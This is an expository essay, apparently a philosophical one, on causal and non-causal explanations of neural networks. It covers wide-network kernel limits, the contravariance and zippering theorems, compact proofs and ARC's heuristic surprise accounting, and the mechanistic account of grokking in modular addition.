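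Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that renormalisation shows that details are irrelevant, but not why. The cerebellum, for example, appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, but knowing this doesn't tell us why. He also doubts that we need to know why. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical, and we can accept that explanation without knowing why colour makes no difference or why so many things are round. If every shared feature needed its own explanation before it could explain anything, we would need an endless series of explanations.

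For Povich, a minimal model explains by representing what the behaviour depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. For example, the ordinary equations of fluid flow need an extra term to describe many liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped particles favour one direction. The coin example suggests that he is only half right. Its mathematics does show why the original shape stops mattering, since each step halves what is left of it. But he is right that irrelevance isn't the whole explanation. The width of the final curve still depends on the variance, so it can't be predicted from the irrelevance of the shape alone.

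### Explanations that ignore the route

In other cases the outcome doesn't depend on where a system started. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation of 40 males and 60 females has 120 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so males have three offspring on average and females have two. Parents who tend to have sons therefore have more grandchildren, and their genes spread until males are no longer scarce. When females are scarce, the same process favors parents who tend to have daughters.

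The philosopher Elliott Sober called this type of explanation an equilibrium explanation. In a passage from *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) that Povich quotes, Sober writes that a causal explanation shows how an event was in fact produced, whereas an equilibrium explanation shows that it would have occurred whichever of several causal routes the system had taken. Rice argues in *Moving Beyond Causes* (2013) that many such explanations are too idealised to represent the actual causes accurately. They can still be used to answer what-if questions. For example, Fisher's argument implies that if raising a son took twice the resources of raising a daughter, the population would settle at one son for every two daughters.

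Training sometimes leads to the same result from different starting points. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, its output is *w*, and the right output is 2. The squared error is (*w* − 2)², so a training step of size 0.1 removes a fifth of the distance to 2. Whether *w* starts at −10 or at 50, it will be within 0.001 of 2 after 50 steps. A deep network's weights, however, can settle in many different places, as the swapped units in the two alarms show. But if the network is wide enough, its outputs can behave as simply as this single weight.

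### How random weights average out

Take a network with one hidden layer of *n* units:

> f(x) = (1/√n) × [a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙx + bₙ)]

Every *a*, *w* and *b* starts as an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing by √n keeps the starting output about the same size at any width. In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that, across random starts, the outputs of such a network follow a bell curve as *n* grows, for the same reason that sums of coin tosses do. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler worked out what happens when the network is trained. In outline:

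1. A training step on one input also changes the output for other inputs. If the output at x′ is too high by *e*, a small step of size η changes the output at *x* by about −ηeΘ(x, x′). To get Θ, multiply each weight's effect on the output at *x* by its effect on the output at x′, and add up the products. Θ is the neural tangent kernel.
2. Θ is an average over the *n* units, so the luck of individual draws cancels out. In this network, Θ(0, 0) has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.73/√n, which is 0.17 for 100 units and 0.017 for 10,000. In the limit, every random start gives the same Θ.
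3. Because all the units share the work of correcting an error, each weight has to move only by an amount of order 1/√n. Hardly any unit changes which inputs it responds to, so Θ stays nearly constant during training.
4. With Θ constant, the training errors shrink by a fixed linear rule, like the distance from *w* to 2. Unless some combination of the training outputs is impossible to adjust, all the errors go to zero.

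If the starting output is zero everywhere, the trained network computes

> f(x) = c₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + cₘΘ(x, xₘ)

where x₁ to xₘ are the training inputs and the constants *c* are the ones that make *f* correct on all of them. No starting weight appears in this formula.

We can try this on the incubator alarm by training the network on three temperatures, with desired scores of 1 at −3, −2 at 0, and 1 at 3. In the infinite limit, the formula gives a score of −1.05 at one degree from the target and 0.01 at two degrees, in either direction. The original alarm's rule, |*x*| − 2, gives −1 and 0. So from any typical random start, the very wide network nearly recovers that rule after training on three examples.

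If their starting outputs aren't zero, two networks will agree on the training examples but may differ elsewhere, because each still depends partly on the random function it started with. Engineers can remove this dependence by subtracting the starting output.

In deeper networks, each unit in the second hidden layer adds up terms from every unit in the first, so in the limit it also makes no difference whether the weights between those layers come from coin tosses or from a bell curve with the same variance. This is the kind of irrelevance that interests Batterman and Rice. The explanation should also satisfy Povich, because the derivation shows what the trained function does depend on, including the activation function, the number of layers, the variance of the weights and the training examples.

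### Networks that learn features

The third step in the argument also limits what the argument can explain. If hardly any unit changes, the hidden layer remains the random collection it was at the start. Real image networks learn edge detectors. The kernel can't explain why two networks learn similar ones, because training doesn't create any in this limit.

Infinitely wide networks also differ from finite ones in accuracy. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated the kernel for an infinitely wide convolutional network. It classified about 77 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, about six percentage points fewer than a finite network of the same design after ordinary training. The same year, Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach argued that the weights stay almost still because of how the network is scaled, not because of its width. Even a small network can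 behave this way if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that networks with a different scaling keep learning features however wide they become. In 2023 Nikhil Vyas and colleagues trained networks of several widths with this kind of scaling. On an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, sufficiently wide networks had similar internal representations and made nearly the same predictions for individual images throughout training. On ImageNet and on text, the differences between widths grew during training. Width therefore seems to become irrelevant in some networks that learn features, but there is no comparably simple formula for what they will learn.

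*Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* argues that an idealised model can explain a real system when both are in the same universality class. By that standard, the fixed kernel is a good model of a network whose units barely change during training, but not of an equally wide network whose units become edge detectors.

### Can a model explain itself?

Grimsley worried that a model can't explain a trained model, since the trained model would have to explain itself. This difficulty disappears when the thing to be explained is a resemblance between many networks. The infinitely wide network is a different object from any of them, since nobody can run one, and in any case the averaging, not the infinitely wide network, explains the resemblance.

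Grimsley also asks for an explanation that covers both the network and the trained model it produces. The derivation for very wide networks with a fixed kernel does this, because it starts from the design and the training procedure and ends with the function the trained model computes. It doesn't matter that real networks have finitely many units. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, makes a similar point about networks as models of the brain. A model needs to be accurate only about the features that scientists attribute to the system, and nobody claims that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons.

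### Few ways to do a hard job

Networks also resemble brains in some respects. Researchers record the activity of neurons, for example in the visual cortex, and try to predict it from a weighted sum of the activations of units in a network trained to recognise objects. In many such studies, networks that perform better on their task also predict the neurons better. Early layers tend to match early visual areas, and later layers tend to match later areas.

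In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins explained such resemblances with what they call the contravariance principle. For networks of a fixed size, a harder task has fewer and less varied solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

For example, suppose an alarm sounds when the incubator is more than *p* degrees above target or more than *q* degrees below it, where *p* and *q* are whole numbers from 0 to 9. That gives 100 possible rules.

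| What the alarm must do | Rules that succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Sound at −3 and 3, stay quiet at 0 | 9 |
| Also stay quiet at −1 and 1 | 4 |
| Also stay quiet at −2 and 2 | 1 |

Logically, adding requirements can never increase the number of solutions. But even a few solutions can be very different from one another, and many sets of weights can compute the same rule. The principle therefore needs a more precise statement before anyone can prove it.

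In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a non-causal explanation of why different networks end up alike, for networks with ReLU or a smoothed version of it. They compare two networks at each layer by the summed input to each unit before the activation function. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's sums into the other's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if the units themselves match one to one, apart from rescaling. Weak alignment looks like a much looser condition because the map can mix all the units.

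Their first theorem shows that the two conditions can coincide. Suppose network A has two units with sums z₁ and z₂, and network B mixes them, so that its sums are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The networks are weakly aligned at this layer. Now hold z₂ at 5 and let z₁ be −1, 0 and 1:

| Output after ReLU | z₁ = −1 | z₁ = 0 | z₁ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's first unit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A's second unit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
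| B's first unit | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B's second unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any weighted sum of B's outputs changes by equal steps here, but A's first unit doesn't change and then jumps by 1. If A's next layer uses that unit, no linear map can make the next layers match. So if two networks are weakly aligned at *both* layers, their functions must bend in the same places, which means the units that produce those bends must match.

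The theorem covers only units that are used. A ReLU unit is used if the data fall on both sides of its bend and its weight in the next layer is not zero. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a layer by *m*, the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given design can reach a chosen loss. In a layer of *d* units, the share that must match is at least *m*/*d*. The colleague's proof shows that the incubator task needs two units, so the guaranteed share is 100 per cent for a layer of two and 67 per cent for a layer of three. A second theorem extends the result to networks that are only approximately aligned.

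### From the last layer to the first

To explain why two networks would be weakly aligned in the first place, Yamins and Nayebi prove that alignment at a late layer spreads backwards through the earlier ones, which they call zippering. The proof assumes that every layer involved is minimal, which roughly means that no unit's function duplicates another's or can be built from those of the others. It must also handle groups of layers that transform their input and then undo the transformation, since adding such a group to one network wouldn't change its output. For minimal networks, the theorem rules out most of these cases and shows that the rest occur only for a measure-zero set of parameters, which a random draw would hit with probability zero.

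Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so there is an approximate version of this theorem too:

> share of units aligned ≥ 1 − e²(L₁L₂…)² / ((1 − θ)²d)

Here *e* is the mismatch at the late layer, θ is how accurately each unit must match, and each *L* limits how much the mismatch can grow over one step backwards. Suppose *d* = 1,000, θ = 0.9, *e*² = 0.01 and every *L* is 2. Then at least 98 per cent of the units must align two layers back, but the formula guarantees nothing five layers back. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate the constants for any standard design, so we can't yet say how far back the guarantee reaches in a real network.

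They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably mathematically inevitable", given minimality and a hard enough task. There are at least three reasons for caution.

The late layers have to match in their scores, and solving the same task doesn't ensure this. A second incubator alarm could triple the first alarm's positive scores, leave the rest unchanged, and still sound at the same temperatures, but neither alarm's score would be a linear function of the other's.

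It is also unclear how close real networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most units in a layer, and they note that larger language models keep improving. These points are suggestive, but they acknowledge that measuring *m* would require experiments such as removing units or retraining narrower networks.

Finally, a set with measure zero is negligible only if training doesn't favour it. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to think that it does, but leave the question open. The question matters because a network can end up in such a set. The broken incubator alarm started with a weight of exactly zero, which has probability zero under any bell curve, and training kept the weight at zero.

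### How alike are trained networks?

The term "zippering" comes from an experiment by Imran Thobani and colleagues, including Yamins and Nayebi. They trained several networks with the same architecture on ImageNet from different random initializations. A linear map from one network's activations predicted another's quite well before each activation function, but much worse after it. The next layer's weights then made the networks similar again. Yamins and Nayebi take the divergence as a sign that the units are used. It also suggests that the units match only partially, because units that differed only by a positive scale factor would still match after ReLU. They attribute the remaining mismatch to directions that don't matter for the task and vary between initializations.

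The best-known evidence that different kinds of network end up alike comes from "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. It proposes that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared representation of the world. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took about a thousand pictures with captions, found each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to the vision model and each caption's ten nearest according to the language model, and measured the overlap. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, although chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether to call this strong agreement. They suggested that networks converge partly because fewer representations are good for many tasks than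 for a few, which is close to contravariance.

Yamins and Nayebi distinguish the two claims. Contravariance is about two solutions to the same task, so it predicts that they will agree much more closely than one would expect of networks that learned different tasks in the same world.

Several results from 2025 support some form of convergence. Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between the vectors of different text-embedding models without showing it any text that both models had encoded. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. Yamins and Nayebi also cite Christopher Wolfram and Aaron Schein, who compared several dozen language models and found similar patterns at corresponding relative depths, even when the models had different numbers of layers.

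Other results count against the stronger claims. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that common measures of similarity rise with a network's width and depth, even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though networks still tended to agree about which items were neighbours. Measures can also disagree with one another. In a study that Yamins and Nayebi cite, three popular ways of scoring networks against brain data correlated at only 0.64 to 0.73. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that duplicated units and uneven sampling of neurons could explain the differences.

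In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that drew the same picture of a skull but had different internals. One had been evolved by people who repeatedly chose images they liked, and the other had learned the picture through ordinary training. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open or close the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the whole image. The comparison shows that matching outputs can reveal very little about internals when the zippering theorem's conditions aren't met. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the networks used activation functions that the theorem doesn't cover.

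Yamins and Nayebi argue that units in different transformers can match within the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, but not in the residual stream, the running total to which those parts add their results. A 2025 study by Chaitanya Kapoor and colleagues found little sign of matching units in vision transformers, possibly because it examined the residual stream.

### The task as a cause

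Yamins and Nayebi report that Ann Huang and colleagues gave recurrent networks harder tasks and found that the networks' dynamics became more alike across random starts, even as their weights became more different. If nothing else that mattered changed with the task, then on Woodward's account the task's difficulty is a cause of the resemblance. Cao and Yamins also put their view in causal terms, saying that a system is intelligible when we understand how its behaviour depends on the factors that cause it.

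The scarcity of solutions, by contrast, is what Ross calls a mathematical constraint. Only one of the 100 alarm rules passes the hardest test in the table, and this was true before anybody built an alarm. It would still be true if engineers guessed the weights instead of training networks. An engineer can choose the test, but the number of rules that pass it follows from arithmetic.

The question "Why did these two networks turn out alike?" therefore has a partly causal answer: training led both networks to solutions, and the solutions to that task are alike. The second part is mathematical if there is a proof of it. The question "Why are all minimal solutions to this task alike?" needs only the mathematical part, and its answer is non-causal on both Lange's account and the extended counterfactual account.

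The explanation from width divides into causal and non-causal parts at a different point, because its proof describes the training procedure. When we ask why very wide networks *trained in small steps from random weights* agree, the procedure is part of the question and the rest is mathematics. To explain why two networks in a particular laboratory agree, we also have to say that somebody made them wide, scaled them in a certain way and trained them in small steps, all of which could have been otherwise. Philosophers disagree about how far the irrelevance of causal details makes an explanation non-causal. Sullivan (2019) disputes the common use of renormalisation as an example of non-causal explanation, and on Skow's view, learning that a cause made no difference is still learning about causes.

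The causal part is much harder to establish for brains. An engineer knows which task she trained a network on, but nobody knows exactly which tasks shaped a monkey's visual cortex, or whether the cortex is a minimal solution to any of them. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. If that is wrong, the theorems are still true, but they don't explain why the monkey's neurons resemble the network's units.

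## Proofs as explanations of a single network

The theorems about width, retrieval and alignment cover whole classes of networks. A proof can also be about one trained network, and the simplest way to get such a proof is to run the network on every possible input. A network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and count the mistakes. The record of that run proves how accurate the network is, but like the list of 5,040 failed routes through Königsberg, it doesn't explain why the result holds.

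### Sixteen numbers on a calculator

Philosophers of mathematics distinguish proofs that only show *that* a theorem is true from proofs that also show *why*. One of Lange's examples uses the keys of a calculator:

> 7 8 9
> 4 5 6
> 1 2 3

Type the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal, in either direction, and then type them again in reverse order. The result, such as 123321 or 951159, is always divisible by 37. There are only 16 of these numbers, so 16 divisions prove the theorem, but they leave it looking like a coincidence. A better proof starts from the fact that the three digits are evenly spaced, so we can write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The six-digit number is then

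> 111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1,221 is 33 × 37. For Lange, the striking thing about the theorem is that it treats all 16 numbers alike, and this proof explains it by finding something they have in common.

Mark Steiner proposed a different test in 1978. On his account, an explanatory proof relies on a property that characterises something in the theorem, and we can see how the result changes when we vary that property. The algebra passes this test too. The digits 1, 3 and 5 don't form a line on the keypad, but they are evenly spaced, and 135531 is divisible by 37. The digits 1, 2 and 4 are unevenly spaced, and 124421 is not divisible by 37.

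Buijsman thinks accounts of explanatory proof apply less well to machine learning because people want explanations of outputs, not of theorems. But "this network is right on at least 95 per cent of its inputs" is a theorem if somebody can prove it, and it is reasonable to ask why it is true.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. Each network has a single attention head, which gives every number a share of attention and then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 63, 60, 10 and 2, for example, 63 gets about 41 times as much attention as 60, or nearly 98 per cent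 of the total.

Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate the bound. They also counted the "unexplained dimensions", the separate numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were right.

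| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The cubic proof avoids most of the computation by using a fact about attention. Suppose the input is 20, 50, 30, 10, and we want to know whether the network might output some wrong answer instead of 50. The lead of 50 over that answer depends on a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Multiplying by the total weight preserves the lead's sign and turns it into a plain sum with one term for each number. If we replace the 20 with a second 30, or the 30 with a second 20, at least one of the two new sums must be no larger than the original. So if the network is right on both altered inputs, it is right on the original.

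The proof therefore only has to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network computes its answer) and one other. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which gives the proof its name. A further step accounts for the order of the numbers, which hardly affects these networks.

### Why understanding shortens a proof

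To improve on the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues needed to know more about the weights. The attention a number receives could depend on both that number and the last one, which would require a table of 64 × 64 entries. When they split this table into simple patterns, one pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next, and it hardly varied with the last number. A proof that uses this pattern can replace the table with a list of 64 values and a limit on the error, instead of going through every entry.

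The list fits some of the 151 networks better than others. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks that the list fitted better, which suggests that a more faithful account of a network supports a stronger proof. This is a correlation, and in the type of proof where it was clearest, the fit accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

A similar comparison can help researchers choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research teams gave incompatible accounts of how a network performs the operations of a mathematical group (combining rotations, for example). Wilson Wu and colleagues later gave a more detailed account that led to a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reflect several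 virtues of an explanation, including accuracy and simplicity. They aren't entirely neutral, since Jaburi helped write one of the proofs in the original paper.

### How small errors add up

A proof must allow for the worst case of anything it leaves out. Suppose two parts of a network add *y* and −*y* to a score, where *y* is either 0 or 10. Together they always add zero. But if a proof bounds each part separately, the worst case is 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it can only guarantee that the total is at least −10. It leaves out the fact that *y* has the same value in both parts.

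We can avoid this loss by moving the −*y* into the same calculation as the *y* before looking for the worst case. Gross and colleagues used this kind of trick in the sub-cubic proof, and without it the guaranteed accuracy fell from 70 to 35 per cent.

The trick works only when we know how the parts are related. A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case to 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that determine attention, the upper bound they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

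Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers as combinations of shared features. The proof carries an error limit forward through the layers:

> new limit = K × old limit + error added in this layer

where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If *K* is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the limit after ten layers is above 10.

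In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for a single layer but not for the whole model. One source of error is that several features affect the same unit. Penalising this during training raised the strongest feature's share of a unit's input from 30 to 80 per cent, but it also increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20 per cent. This is progress on one term of the sum, but the method still can't prove anything useful about a complete language model.

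### Assuming that nothing is hidden

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must rule out every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways nobody has any reason to suspect. Mathematicians face the same difficulty with π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect anything else.

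ARC's alternative is a heuristic argument, which assumes by default that there is no hidden structure and changes its estimate if somebody finds some. The main rule is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state for averages. If we know nothing about how *X* and *Y* are related, we should estimate that

> average of XY = average of X × average of Y

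Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If *x* and *x* + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs up to *N*, or about 5,200 below a million. But if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate to about 6,900. Allowing for primes being more common among smaller numbers raises it to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

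The same rule predicts thousands of pairs of primes that differ by *one*, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in each pair is even. A heuristic argument can therefore give a completely wrong estimate until somebody notices the relevant fact. Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that would weigh such arguments sensibly, ignoring irrelevant ones and keeping its estimates consistent with proofs, but they knew of none that met all their conditions. They also expect valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse.

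ARC tried the approach on the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The approach came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs had, because it estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

### Counting bits of surprise

ARC also has a way to measure how much a heuristic argument explains, which it calls surprise accounting. A fair coin that lands heads carries one bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row carry ten. The total for an explanation is

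> surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it

The first term counts the things that just happened to work out in the explanation's favour.

Suppose a Boolean network, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, takes ten bits and returns 1 on all 1,024 possible inputs. This is a larger version of ARC's example, which has eight inputs. If we treat each output as a fair coin toss, getting all 1s carries 1,024 bits of surprise.

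We then notice that the output gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate returns 1 for three of the four input combinations, so each output now carries only log₂(4/3), or 0.415, bits.

Next we see that the upper and lower halves of the network mirror each other. Wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The NOT gates are placed so that the lower half always computes the opposite of the upper half. This works because "not both *a* and *b*" means the same as "not *a*, or not *b*". If the upper half computes *u*, the output gate computes "*u* or not *u*", which is always 1. When each half uses every input once, the match involves nine pairs of gates and 19 pairs of connections, at one bit each.

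| What we have noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The output gate is an OR | 1 | 425 | 426 |
| The output gate computes "u or not u" | 29 | 0 | 29 |

These figures depend on what we think the network could have been like. If the output gate could have been any of the 16 functions of two bits, noticing that it is an OR would count as four bits instead of one. There is no agreed way to settle this, so the totals are useful for comparing explanations of one network under the same assumptions but don't measure understanding on an absolute scale.

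### Ten weights and 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied the method to trained networks. The smallest has ten weights, reads two numbers in turn and picks out the smaller. It makes about one mistake in 13,000. The possible inputs divide into several regions, and the network is linear within each. In all but two regions, the signs and relative sizes of a few numbers guarantee the right answer. In those two, the network is accurate only because two coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 12,900, without testing the network on any examples.

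The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of which come from the two near-equalities. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of selection that training needed to produce the network. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal.

ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. It worked out what several units do (one roughly tracks the largest number so far) and used the idea to build a larger network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time. But it could not use this partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31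 August, Hilton (2026) still described that target as surprisingly difficult for networks of this size.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, also from 2026, starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. For example, if the sum entering a ReLU unit follows a standard bell curve, the unit's average output can be calculated as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without running the network on any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it relies on the weights being random. Training can create relationships between units that the method doesn't track, and ARC has not yet found a way to include them.

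### Is a shorter proof a better explanation?

Of two proofs with equally tight bounds, the shorter one may explain more. Shortness alone can't be enough, since "the network is right at least 0 per cent of the time" has a very short proof. Gross and colleagues support the link between shortness and explanation by showing that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer unexplained dimensions. But part of that relationship is guaranteed, because a proof that has to look up a billion separate numbers needs at least a billion steps.

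A proof can also become shorter without adding to our understanding of the network, as when a programmer saves an intermediate result so that the computer needn't calculate it twice. And on the calculator, 16 divisions take about as much work as the algebra, yet only the algebra shows that divisibility by 37 depends on the even spacing of the digits. Shortness seems more likely to be a side effect of basing the proof on something that all the cases share. Such a proof doesn't have to go through the cases one by one, which saves a lot of work when there are 16 million of them but hardly any when there are 16.

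A good score also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, because it is meant as input to an algorithm that calculates an estimate.

### Proofs that follow the computation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, which may seem at odds with their definition of mechanistic interpretability as causal, since a proof from a network's weights is mathematics. The proofs about finding the largest number have two parts. One is a general theorem that covers every network of this design, whatever its weights, such as the result that inputs with three different numbers are enough. By the earlier test for explanations of networks, this part is non-causal.

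The other part is a calculation from the weights of one network. It follows the network's steps, from attention to copying, and uses quantities that an experimenter could change. If she made the head attend equally to every number, the network could no longer identify the largest. The calculation adds up causal contributions, as in Lange's example of the charged wire. So the answer to "Why does this network usually find the largest number?" is mainly causal, even though it takes the form of a proof.

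In the Boolean network, by contrast, we can see that the output must be 1 without knowing what *u* is or following any signal through the upper half. The output would be the same if we replaced the upper half with any other circuit and the lower half with one that computes the opposite. Changing the ten inputs never changes the output, so on Woodward's account none of them causes it. The wiring does matter, since cutting a connection could make the network return 0. But once the layout is fixed, the result follows from it logically, as with the bridges of Königsberg.

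Heuristic arguments are harder to classify. They can't be explanations by constraint in Lange's sense, because they don't show that the result had to occur. They show that it was to be expected if they overlook nothing relevant, which is closer to Hempel's idea of explanation. The argument for thousands of pairs of primes that differ by one fails this condition, so it explains nothing, however natural its assumption seemed. ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic", but one of its researchers admits that the term has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rules out sampling, but it doesn't distinguish causal arguments from non-causal ones.

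Even ARC's explanation of the ten-weight network depends on a fact it doesn't explain, which is that two coefficients agree to one part in 2,048. It derives the low error rate from this agreement, but with other weights the coefficients could have differed. They agree because training repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce the network's errors, and that is a causal explanation.

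## One network explained causally and non-causally

ARC had no theorem about why training makes two coefficients agree in its ten-weight network. For another small task, adding numbers on a clock face, researchers have both a detailed account of what trained networks do and theorems about why some networks should do it.

### Adding on a clock face

A meeting that starts at ten and lasts three hours ends at one. This is addition modulo 12, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 12. Researchers usually replace 12 with a prime *p*. The network receives two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to *p* − 1 and scores every possible answer *c*. Its answer is the *c* with the highest score.

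One way to do this is to turn numbers into angles. Pick a whole number *k* from 1 to *p* − 1, called the frequency, and give each number *n* the angle 2π*kn*/*p*. To add two numbers, add their angles. To score a candidate *c*, subtract its angle and take the cosine:

> score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that *p* divides *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*). Since *p* is prime and doesn't divide *k*, it must divide *a* + *b* − *c*, and only the right answer meets that condition. With *p* = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2:

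| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency is enough to find the correct answer, but that answer's lead over the best wrong one may be small. With *p* = 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores across frequencies increases the lead.

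### What the ablations showed

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs with *p* = 113. The network soon memorised these pairs, but its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

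Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines of the inputs in the network's first layer, at only a few frequencies. The later layers combine them by identities such as

> cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where *w* is 2π*k*/*p*. Five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) did nearly all the work, and a weighted sum of the five matching cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

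A close fit doesn't show that the network uses these quantities, so the team also removed parts of the computation:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Removing any of the other 51 did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores cut the loss by 70 per cent.
- The ReLU layer carries a sine and a cosine for each frequency, or ten directions in all. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

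The first two experiments change the scores themselves, so they show which parts of the output matter but not what produced them. The third is better evidence about the mechanism, because it changes values inside the network. In another test, the team replaced 433 of the 512 ReLU units with formulas made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change.

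This is a causal explanation by Woodward's standard. It uses a lot of trigonometry, but the trigonometry serves to keep track of what each part contributes, much as the mathematics does in an explanation of a comet's orbit.

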